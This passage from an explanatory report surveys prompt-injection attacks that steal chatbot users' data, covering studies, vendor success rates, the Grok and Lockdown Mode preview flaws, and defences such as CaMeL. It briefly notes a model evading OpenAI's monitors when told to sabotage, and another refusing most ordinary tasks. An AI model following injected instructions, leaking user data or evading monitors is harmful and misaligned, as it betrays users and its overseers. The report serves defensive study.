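
The researchers tried every request on every task with six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Most of the models leaked some data in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%.

Results differed widely between requests, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of tasks when the attacker's request left out the password, and in none when the attacker asked only for the password. Only Llama 4 ever complied with the password-only request.

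Asking for the password along with other details worked better, partly because the researchers counted an attack as a success if any item leaked, even if the agent gave out the balance but refused the password. But some models also leaked the password itself more often. When the attacker asked for one other detail, GPT-3.5 leaked the password in three of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 in two, while the other four models never did. When the attacker asked for two other details, four of the six models leaked it at least once, though GPT-3.5 no longer did.

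Alizadeh and colleagues think the refusals come from safety training, which is plausible. Developers would train a model to refuse a request for a password alone, but the same request looks more routine in the middle of a list. They did not test this explanation. With only 16 tasks per request, a difference of two or three leaks could be due to chance, but they found a similar pattern with other sensitive items, including passport and card numbers.

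If they are right, the protection covers only data that a model has learned to recognise as secret, so it might not cover Marta's saved note about her medicine.

Using the correct names of the customer and the model also raised the attack's success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%, while getting either name wrong lowered it to 11.1%. An attacker who emails an employee usually already knows the employee's name.

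### What simple defences achieved

The researchers then added four defences to GPT-4o, one of the more resistant models. The first puts delimiters around whatever the tools return, with an instruction to ignore any commands inside them. The second is a small classifier that scans the same material and stops the agent if it finds an attack. The third repeats the customer's request after every tool result, and the fourth has the agent restrict itself to the tools that the task requires.

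To see whether the results held up, they used language models to help create 32 more banking tasks, for a total of 48.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (16 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded (48 tasks) | Work completed when not under attack (16 tasks) | Work completed when not under attack (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Delimiters | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
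| Repeated request | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| Restricted tools | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| Detector | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |

On the original tasks, repeating the request appeared to stop every attack but made the agent nearly useless. On the larger set, it barely reduced the agent's usefulness but stopped only about a third of the attacks. The original set was evidently too small to judge a defence by. Even if no attack succeeds in 64 combinations of task and request, the true success rate could be nearly 5%.

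Restricting the agent's tools was the most effective defence on the larger set. An agent that only has to look up a balance doesn't need to send email, so removing the email tool stops an attacker from using it to send out data. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is based on the same idea. The defence can't help when the customer's own task involves sending an email.

Tasks that involved looking up information or managing account access leaked more than payments did. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an injection works better when it resembles the user's own request. This would raise the risk for chatbots with memory and connectors, since people use those features mainly to look things up.

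All six models are now old, so the percentages show how models behaved in 2025. The request, the task and the counting method are likely to keep affecting the results in newer models.

### Success rates for 2026 models

Newer models resist far more attacks. In OpenAI's tests, indirect injections succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77% of attempts against the three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports a corresponding rate of 0.21% for the new model.

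OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The attacks aimed to steal data, delete data, take over systems or make unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. SuperAlign has collected comparable figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's own tests.

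| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's tests, operating a computer | Single attempts | 17.8% |
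| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's tests, operating a computer | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra safeguards on | Anthropic's tests, operating a computer | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's tests, coding with limited tools | Success within 200 attempts | 0% |

Astra's two rates differ by a factor of 40. Repeated attempts account for some of the difference. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a rate of 0.21% becomes about 3.1% after 15 attempts. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the attacks used. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, a model it built to find successful injections, and also used GPT-Red's attacks in its internal test. Gray Swan's test is therefore probably the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

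The formula badly overestimates the attacker's success against Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, it gives an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding within 15 tries and near certainty within 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% within 200 tries. The attempts are not independent, because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail every time in others. Developers therefore have to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

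VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic published attack success rates for four kinds of agent, whereas OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not separate results by kind of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for Astra gives Gray Swan's estimates for one, 10 and 15 attempts. An attacker who automates the work could easily make more than 15. Gray Swan also used a collection of existing attacks, so its estimates may not reflect the success of an attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the next attempt.

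A low success rate per attempt can also be enough for an attacker who has no particular target. If an injected email reaches 10,000 assistants and 0.21% of them follow its instructions, the attacker gets data from 21 people with one round of emails.

The success rate depends as much on who the attacker is as on the number of attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of indirect injection scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in 13%. Testing only with people would have made GPT-5.1 seem much safer than it was.

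OpenAI has retired its older injection test for connectors because recent models pass it almost every time. A model can pass a fixed set of old attacks and still fail against a new one, so a perfect score on that test would not have ruled out another ShadowLeak. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, so Astra is no longer the company's newest model.

OpenAI published one result for Astra that bears on private data. It gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, including requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. An agent can evidently also leak data by misjudging a task. In a separate test of office work, where the main traps were ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra sent data where it should not have gone in 4.5% of cases under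 its default settings.

Anthropic's models have improved too. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model has the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents running the June generation of Claude, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Coding is a relatively favourable case, as the zero result for Opus 4.6 suggests, so users may not get the same protection when Claude operates a browser or reads email.

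Whether an attack works depends heavily on the set-up. In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 78.6% of Anthropic's computer-use tests.

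Irarrázaval had explicitly told his assistant never to reveal credentials or send data out because of anything in an email, and the average participant tried only three times. His instructions could also be this strict because the assistant never had a good reason to share the secret. Marta can't simply forbid her assistant to pass on personal data, because she may want it to give her new address to a removal firm.

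### Asking the user instead

Most published tests measure whether an attacker can obtain data that the chatbot already has. *VORTEXPIA* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies injections that make the chatbot ask its user for more. The planted text presents invented facts about the user as details she supplied earlier, and prompts the model to ask her for them again. The attacker can choose which facts the model asks for.

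The researchers report a success rate of 90.9% for one of their six models, Qwen2.5-72B. This rate is based on scores from two language models, one of them Qwen2.5-72B itself, rather than on how many people gave up their data. The two models scored the chatbot's replies for the number of questions, how sensitive they were and how likely a user was to answer. Most of the test conversations were about mathematics or cryptography, where users might well wonder why a chatbot was asking for personal details such as their age.

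Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often disclosed private information to chatbots set up to extract it. Their attacks also scored highly against two real open-source applications, including one with long-term memory.

The attacker must then collect the answers. Cui and colleagues suggest that a provider might train a later model on the conversation, from which the attacker could extract the facts. This would be slow and unreliable, since the attacker controls neither the training nor what the model memorises. A planted memory like SpAIware's would send the attacker the answers at once. If the attacker combined such a memory with the chatbot's questions, deleting old chats and saved memories would not be enough to protect a user, because the chatbot could ask her for the facts again.

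### Grok: an attack that xAI left open

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. When a user asks Grok to summarise a web page, hidden instructions on the page make it send the user's data to the attacker. The attack is zero-click, and Grok showed no warning in the demonstration.

Accounts differ on how much the attacker could take. The title of Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) refers to "chat histories", and OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack*, a machine-written entry in an incident database, adds passwords. But Adversa AI's technical description lists the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything the user had typed in the current conversation. Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection*, which draws on Adversa's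 report, also limits the theft to the active conversation.

The narrower account of the Grok attack is the right one, because it comes from the people who carried it out. The mention of passwords may come from confusion with Microsoft Copilot, since Ars Technica opened its article on Grok with a password theft through Copilot that other researchers had published that week. Stealing a single conversation can still expose sensitive information, and the one in Adversa's demonstration was about the user's health.

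Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer two further messages in August. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. It published its findings the next day but withheld the text of the working attack.

xAI had received similar warnings before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes how Rehberger made Grok's iPhone app send earlier chat text to an outside server in 2024 by loading an image. xAI asked him many questions over several weeks and then closed all his reports as "Informational". Willison, in a post of the same title, concluded that the company did not seem to be taking the problem seriously, and its response in 2026 supports him.

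Adversa used a related technique to get Google's Gemini to break its safety rules, but the user typed the attack herself and no data was stolen. By August the technique worked much less often, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed its filters or its model.

### What is known about real attacks

Researchers staged the data thefts in all these cases, and none of their reports identifies a victim of a criminal attack. Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and Radware and Varonis knew of no criminal use of ShadowLeak or CoSnitch.

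Microsoft's statements deserve the most weight because the company ran both Copilot and the Teams service through which EchoLeak sent out stolen data, and could at least search its own records for suspicious requests. Radware and Varonis had no such records, so their statements mean only that they had not heard of a case.

Even a provider may have trouble detecting a theft, because a chatbot that reads a page and then opens a web address is usually doing what the user wanted. The requests in Paul's attack on Claude and in ZombieAgent complied with the providers' rules on web addresses. An investigator would need to know what the model had read, what it then sent and whether the user had asked for it.

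Adversa AI advises operators to keep a record of each session, including the exact data that went into every tool call. Without this record, they can't detect an attack or reconstruct one afterwards. Microsoft's audit log, for example, left out changes to Copilot's memory.

OpenAI may now be in a better position because, since Astra's release, it has monitored every outside session in which the model uses tools. It designed the monitoring to catch misconduct by the model, which might include sending a user's mailbox to a stranger. However, the company found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

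The clearest evidence of use outside research is still Microsoft's February 2026 report that companies had tried to plant favourable memories in people's assistants as a form of advertising. Those companies wanted recommendations rather than private data.

Searches of the public web are also poorly suited to finding injections built to steal user data, though they could find hundreds of crude ones. The emails in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would have been in private mailboxes, which web crawlers can't read. Paul's coffee-shop site was public, but it showed its trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

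Counts of criminal attacks that rely on incident databases can be too high, because the databases may list researchers' demonstrations as actual harm. The OECD entry, for example, classifies the Grok flaw as an incident whose harm is "actual and ongoing", although the only theft Adversa described was its own demonstration.

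## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and other limits on outgoing requests

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the sandbox flaws one at a time. In February 2026 it introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many of ChatGPT's outgoing channels at once, whether or not anyone has found an attack that uses them.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-service business accounts. According to the help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

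  - ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages.
  - It may not display images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
  - Deep Research and agent mode are off.
  - Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, cannot use the network, even if the user would approve it.
  - ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse.
  - On personal accounts, connected apps lose live access to outside services.

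Lockdown Mode's browsing limit protects data better than any of the address checks described so far. ChatGPT reads copies of web pages from OpenAI's own store, and OpenAI says no live request leaves its network. The method that got past OpenAI's ban on altered addresses and Claude's browsing rule could still work on the model, so an injected instruction could make it open pages in an order that spells out Marta's name, but the attacker's server would not receive any of the requests.

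Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful. If Marta compares removal firms with it on, she may get last month's prices, or no results for a small firm. She also can't have ChatGPT go through her Gmail or use its personal finance and shopping features. OpenAI lets users turn the mode off for a single chat, and many will presumably do so as soon as they need one of these features.

Lockdown Mode is looser for organisations in that it does not automatically disable every app in a company's workspace, because some of the company's work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them against allowing any action whose results an attacker might see. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, because reading gives an attacker data to steal but is a poor way to send it out. Protection may therefore vary considerably between employees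 who use Lockdown Mode.

### What it leaves alone

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or the use of chats to train OpenAI's models. It also does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent.

Prompt injections can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode through an uploaded file or a stored web page. Because the mode doesn't change how memory works, a hostile file could presumably plant a false memory. Suppose Marta uploads such a file with the mode on, and nothing leaks. A week later, she turns the mode off for one chat so that ChatGPT can read a live page. The planted memory could then influence that chat, where the outgoing channels are open again.

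Lockdown Mode limits requests that leave a conversation, so it doesn't affect the copies OpenAI already holds, and a separate setting controls whether they are used for training. The mode also doesn't make OpenAI delete data sooner, though earlier deletion would leave an attacker less to reach.

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and that data could still leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. An injection can also still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

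### Fixed rules and model judgement

OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that the software applies them the same way every time. If ChatGPT's software will not load images from the web, nothing written in an email can make it load one. But when a model decides whether an email is suspicious, the email is part of the input to that decision, so an attacker can include text meant to sway it, as Paul did with his fake security check.

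A fixed rule can still have gaps. OpenAI's url_safe check approved a domain where anyone could rent space, and Claude's browsing tool followed links that the attacker had set up for it. Such gaps are also reliable for attackers, because an address that the software approves today will probably be approved tomorrow, whereas an injection that depends on the model following it may work one time in five.

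Most of Lockdown Mode's rules are crude enough to avoid this problem. ChatGPT loads no images in this mode, so it doesn't have to tell safe ones from dangerous ones. This restricts the user more than a clever filter would, but it leaves OpenAI less to get wrong.

### Who needs it

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode on 5 June. He liked that its limits are "not evaluated by AI systems that themselves can be subverted", and that it removes a way to send data out, which is the condition for theft that users miss least. But he also concluded that if people with sensitive data need this setting, ChatGPT without it does not give robust protection against a determined attacker.

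He later added a post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey wrote that the mode is "not meant for everyone" and is for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. Stuckey said the loss of features is worthwhile for them. OpenAI's February announcement had gone further, saying most users do not need the mode.

Stuckey's answer addresses who should turn the mode on but does not rebut Willison's inference. OpenAI more or less concedes the point in the same announcement, which introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features that use the network. OpenAI says there that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of these features.

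OpenAI's advice that most users can do without the mode is harder to judge. It makes sense if attackers pick their victims, since few would spend weeks on an attack to read Marta's moving plans. It makes less sense for an attack like ZombieAgent, which could have spread by email to anyone who had connected a mailbox. The best argument for the advice is that nobody has yet identified a victim of a criminal attack of this kind, although such thefts would be hard to notice.

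### A window outside the sandbox

In the same month that OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, it added web page previews to ChatGPT, which let users see a page inside the chat when ChatGPT writes the code for it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that OpenAI's published list of what the mode restricts did not include previews.

To guard against the danger of running such code, OpenAI put each preview in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of ChatGPT. The preview was supposed to ask the user before it contacted an outside server or opened a new window. Check Point found that a preview could open a window outside the sandbox without asking. Lockdown Mode did not apply to that window, so the window could send data to any server.

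The hostile code could arrive in a custom GPT, a shared chat or a prompt that the victim pasted. In ChatGPT Classic, one of OpenAI's desktop apps, the window opened without a click. According to Brinsa, the browser version needed one click on the preview, since a web page usually can't open new windows unprompted. The window looked like part of ChatGPT, and Check Point used it to show a fake software update.

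OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026 by removing the preview's permission to open windows. Before that, it had relied on code to intercept attempts to use the permission. Check Point confirmed that the attack no longer worked and published its findings on 5 November. According to Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, Check Point's report describes no use of the flaw by criminals.

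People who had turned on Lockdown Mode in a personal account in June could therefore have been exposed for up to three and a half months. They had given up live browsing and connectors to close the routes OpenAI knew about, but a feature for viewing web pages left another route open. Check Point's Eli Smadja told The Hacker News that AI security controls are "only as strong as the wider application environment around them".

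### How much of the chat history was exposed

The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says the researchers gained access to the "entire chat history". Duggan, who read Check Point's report in full, writes that a custom GPT could send out "the whole chat history". Readers could easily take either phrase to mean every conversation saved in the account.

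The demonstration was apparently narrower. Brinsa describes a custom GPT that sent chat messages to Check Point's server while the victim was talking to it. The Hacker News, which received a report from Check Point, also mentions chat messages. 송 (2026) reports in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* that the attack exposed the whole conversation and any uploaded files. The "history" was most likely that of the current chat, and none of these accounts describes Check Point retrieving older chats.

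Memory stays on in Lockdown Mode, so a hostile prompt in an ordinary chat might also have made ChatGPT write remembered details into the preview. This is a guess, and Check Point is not reported to have shown it.

In late October, the security company Parameter Labs described a different flaw that fits the headline better. A shared ChatGPT link could run an attacker's code with the victim's login after one click on a preview. That code could presumably request saved conversations directly, without prompt injection. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were separate but affected the same component.

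### What other defences can guarantee

Most defences against prompt injection lower the chance that an attack will work, and a few rule out some kinds of attack altogether. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) puts model training, filters and special markings for outside text in the first group. All of these depend on behaviour that a model has learned, so they can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

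| Defence | What makes the decision | What it guarantees | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | The model | Nothing | Claude suspected an injection and saved the false memory anyway |
| Input classifier | A second model | Nothing | EchoLeak's email read like ordinary office guidance |
| Address check | A fixed rule, in most cases | ChatGPT or Claude opens only permitted addresses | Attackers spelled out data by choosing among permitted addresses |
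| User confirmation | The user | Data does not leave by that route without a yes | The data took a route that did not ask |
| Lockdown Mode | Fixed rules | Data does not leave through the features it turns off | Page previews were still on |

Training can be a worthwhile defence even though it guarantees nothing, and it doesn't remove any features for the user. But *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, notes that defences that look effective against a fixed set of attacks may fail once an attacker adapts to them.

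User confirmation has two weaknesses. Data may leave without triggering the question, as happened with the page previews and with the domain-name lookups that Check Point Research found in the code sandbox. The user may also say yes, as the victims of ShadowLeak probably would have. OpenAI seems to have designed Lockdown Mode with the second weakness in mind, because the mode removes the user's option to approve network access for Canvas code.

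### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also decide in advance which abilities an agent may have at the same time, instead of checking each request. Meta proposed a simple version of this, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

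The rule is close to Willison's three conditions for theft, but its third property is broader and covers an agent that can delete files even if it cannot send anything out. An agent with only two of the properties cannot carry out the thefts described so far, as long as the developer has correctly identified which properties it has.

The three properties are hard to count when a chatbot has memory. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read a hostile file and has access to private data, and saving a memory changes something, so on a strict reading it still has all three. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so it can miss attacks that use memory to carry information from one session to the next. A chatbot might read a stranger's document on Monday and save a memory from it, then read the user's mail on Tuesday with that memory in its prompt. Neither session breaks the rule unless the developer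 treats the saved memory as untrustworthy input.

The rule also gives developers little help with what people most want from these products. An assistant that reads a user's email and answers the easy messages needs all three properties at once, so under the rule it still needs human supervision.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to let an agent keep all three abilities by controlling how they interact. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and act while a second reads untrusted text.

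Suppose Marta asks an assistant that runs on CaMeL to send her list of furniture to the removal firm that wrote to her. The first model sees only her request, a trusted source, and writes a short program:

  1. Find the latest email from the removal firm.
  2. Have the second model extract the firm's address from that email.
  3. Open the furniture list.
  4. Email the list to the address from step 2.

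The program is complete before the assistant opens any email. Separate software then runs it. The first model never sees the email, and the second model, which reads it, has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to search Marta's old chats for her medicine, the second model may try to obey, but it can only put odd text into the slot for the address and can't add a fifth step to the program.

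This protects the plan but not the information that passes through it. Hidden text in the email could make the second model return the attacker's address, and step 4 would then send him the furniture list. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. Before each tool use, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules and allows or refuses the action.

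One of their example rules forbids sending a direct message to an address that comes from an untrusted source. Such a rule would stop the theft in Marta's case, but it would also block the legitimate version of the task, because the firm's real address comes from the same email and is also labeled untrusted. The developer can loosen the rule or have Marta confirm the address. Asking her works better here than in most of the earlier cases, since she would see only one address and could compare it with the firm's website.

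### What CaMeL costs

Planning is hard for CaMeL's first model because it has to write a program for results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read a search result before choosing its next step. The model also needs the format of those results in advance, so developers have to describe in detail what every tool returns.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on 112 professional tasks, in which one agent hands parts of the work to four specialised ones. They ran the tasks with five models, first without CaMeL and then with it in every agent. The completion rate fell for all five models, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

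Newer models therefore seem to lose less performance for the same protection, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any rules about data labels, because the results would have depended on which rules they chose. A company would need such rules to stop private data from reaching the wrong person, and they would probably block some legitimate work too.

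### When untrusted text becomes an instruction

The same study found a weakness in CaMeL when several agents work together. In the example, a user asked the agents to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to someone else.

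The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, and each agent treats a request from the agent above it as a message from its user. The third agent's planning model therefore treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that any such hierarchy with an untrusted source loses CaMeL's guarantee, even if each agent satisfies it alone.

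Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The software refuses to put anything that came from a tool into the instructions. The team tested it against 949 injection attempts per model, in an adapted version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
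| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The low rates in the first column do not all have the same explanation. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task either. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test.

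GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL reduced the work it completed by 13 points. The researchers justify that loss by arguing that the test may contain only attacks the model already handles, and that large-scale testing with adaptive attacks has broken every leading model so far. Even if the test is representative, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. That risk may be tolerable for a list of furniture, but a hospital or a bank would have more reason to accept the lost work in return for a limit that does not depend on which attacks the testers thought of.

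Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. An attacker can still plant text that affects which branch of a program runs, but cannot make the program do anything that was not already in it. If Marta's program accepts the quote when the price is below a certain amount and otherwise asks for another, a dishonest email can trigger either action.

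Saved memories seem to pose the same problem over a longer period. In the SpAIware attack, ChatGPT saved a stranger's text as one of its own notes, and the note reappeared in the next conversation. A CaMeL-style chatbot would have to keep the "untrusted" label on such a memory for as long as it existed and keep the memory away from the planning model. Many saved memories would then be of little use for planning, though Marta has memory switched on largely so that the chatbot can plan around what it knows about her.

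### Checking the plan first, and a test with terminal commands

CaMeL normally checks each action against its rules as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole program before it starts. Their software maps everything the program could do, and a standard verification tool searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries again.

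This catches problems that depend on the order of events, such as an agent that acts first and asks for approval afterwards. It also avoids stopping a job halfway through. But the map simplifies loops, so the check can reject safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still can't be checked until the program runs.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested defences for agents that run terminal commands, with less encouraging results. It used a simpler gate built on CaMeL's principle rather than CaMeL itself. The gate sets its rules from the user's request and then ignores anything about them in outside text. Neither this gate nor Progent, another system for restricting an agent's privileges, measurably reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut useful work by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with recorded figures. Of the defences added in this part of the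 study, only a model trained to resist injections did measurably better.

*INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and the setting was unfavourable. CaMeL's rules work best when each tool does one thing, so that "send email" can have a rule about recipients. A terminal can read files, change them and contact other computers, so a gate that has to allow ordinary commands will let a lot through. ChatGPT and Claude offer both kinds of tool, often in the same conversation.

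## What providers keep, and how retention changes the loss

Developers built address checks, Lockdown Mode and CaMeL to keep stored data from getting out. Deleting conversations also limits a theft, because it leaves less data for an injected instruction to fetch. But deletion helps only if it removes the copy the model can read, and many of the retention periods in providers' terms apply to other copies.

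### Terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table lists the consumer terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its related help pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. All date from the second half of 2026. The last column applies to users who have left memory and chat-history search on.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Kind of store |
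|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Reachable |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them | Back-end |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No period given | 72 hours | Back-end once the chat is over |
| Memories | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days in logs | No period given | Saved instructions stay until the user deletes them | Reachable, apart from the logs |
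| Uploaded files | Until the user deletes them from the Library | No period given | Same as saved chats | Reachable |
| Chats flagged or reviewed for safety | Longer than 30 days if security requires it | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years | Back-end |
| Use for training | Yes, unless the user turns it off | If the user allows it, for up to 5 years | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Back-end |

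These periods have exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer if it has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account, or if the law requires it, as under a legal hold. Anthropic keeps its safety systems' scores for flagged chats for up to seven years. If a user clicks the thumbs-up button under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic may keep the related data for five years.

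Human reviewers at Google read some chats. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, so deleting the account's history doesn't delete them.

Google keeps a temporary Gemini chat for 72 hours, but Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of the chat when it answers. An injected instruction presumably can't reach anything older, although Google still has a copy in case of a system failure.

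Google also ties retention to connectors. If Marta turns off "Keep activity", Google holds her future chats for only 72 hours and stops training on them, unless she sends feedback. She also loses Gemini's connection to Gmail and her other Google Workspace files, which removes what is probably the largest store of data an attacker could have reached.

### Anthropic's five years

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its models only on the chats of consumers who had explicitly agreed. It then began using chats unless the user opted out, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). For users who allow training, Anthropic may now keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years. This applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after the setting is on.

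If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic does not use it to train later models, but it doesn't remove the chat from training runs already under way or from finished models.

The five-year period makes no difference to an attack like Paul's, because the chats in the training systems are back-end copies. The risk from such an attack depends on how long the chat stays in the user's own history, and Anthropic sets no limit on that.

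King and colleagues give Anthropic's retention period for users who opt out of training as 30 days. That period starts when the user deletes a chat, so someone who opts out but never deletes anything can still have years of conversations for Claude to search.

### Microsoft, Meta and the Stanford review

King's group at Stanford University read 28 policies and help pages from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group coded the documents by hand, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The developers generally excluded business customers' data from training, so an employee's chats at work may be better protected than her chats at home.

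At that time, Microsoft let Copilot's consumer users opt out of training and did not train on the contents of uploaded files. It was the only one of the six to describe removing names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. Meta offered no clear way to opt out and set no fixed limit on how long it kept chats. Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider that they routinely saw information that identified users.

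Besides the back-end copies described above, both companies' chatbots kept information about users between conversations, and Microsoft's did so by default. An attacker could use an injected instruction to request that information.

The researchers had trouble finding the terms. OpenAI spread them across at least six documents, and several companies put important facts in help pages but not in their main privacy policies. A user would have had to read most of these documents to learn how much an attacker could take from her account.

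### Does deleting a chat delete the memories?

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so Marta has to delete both. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it on again.

In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a new memory system for ChatGPT. The older system wrote memories during a conversation, often in response to a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many past chats and keeps revising what ChatGPT knows. For example, if a note says that a user is going to Singapore in July, the system updates it after the trip to say that they went. Deleting one note from a system like this achieves little while the conversations behind it remain.

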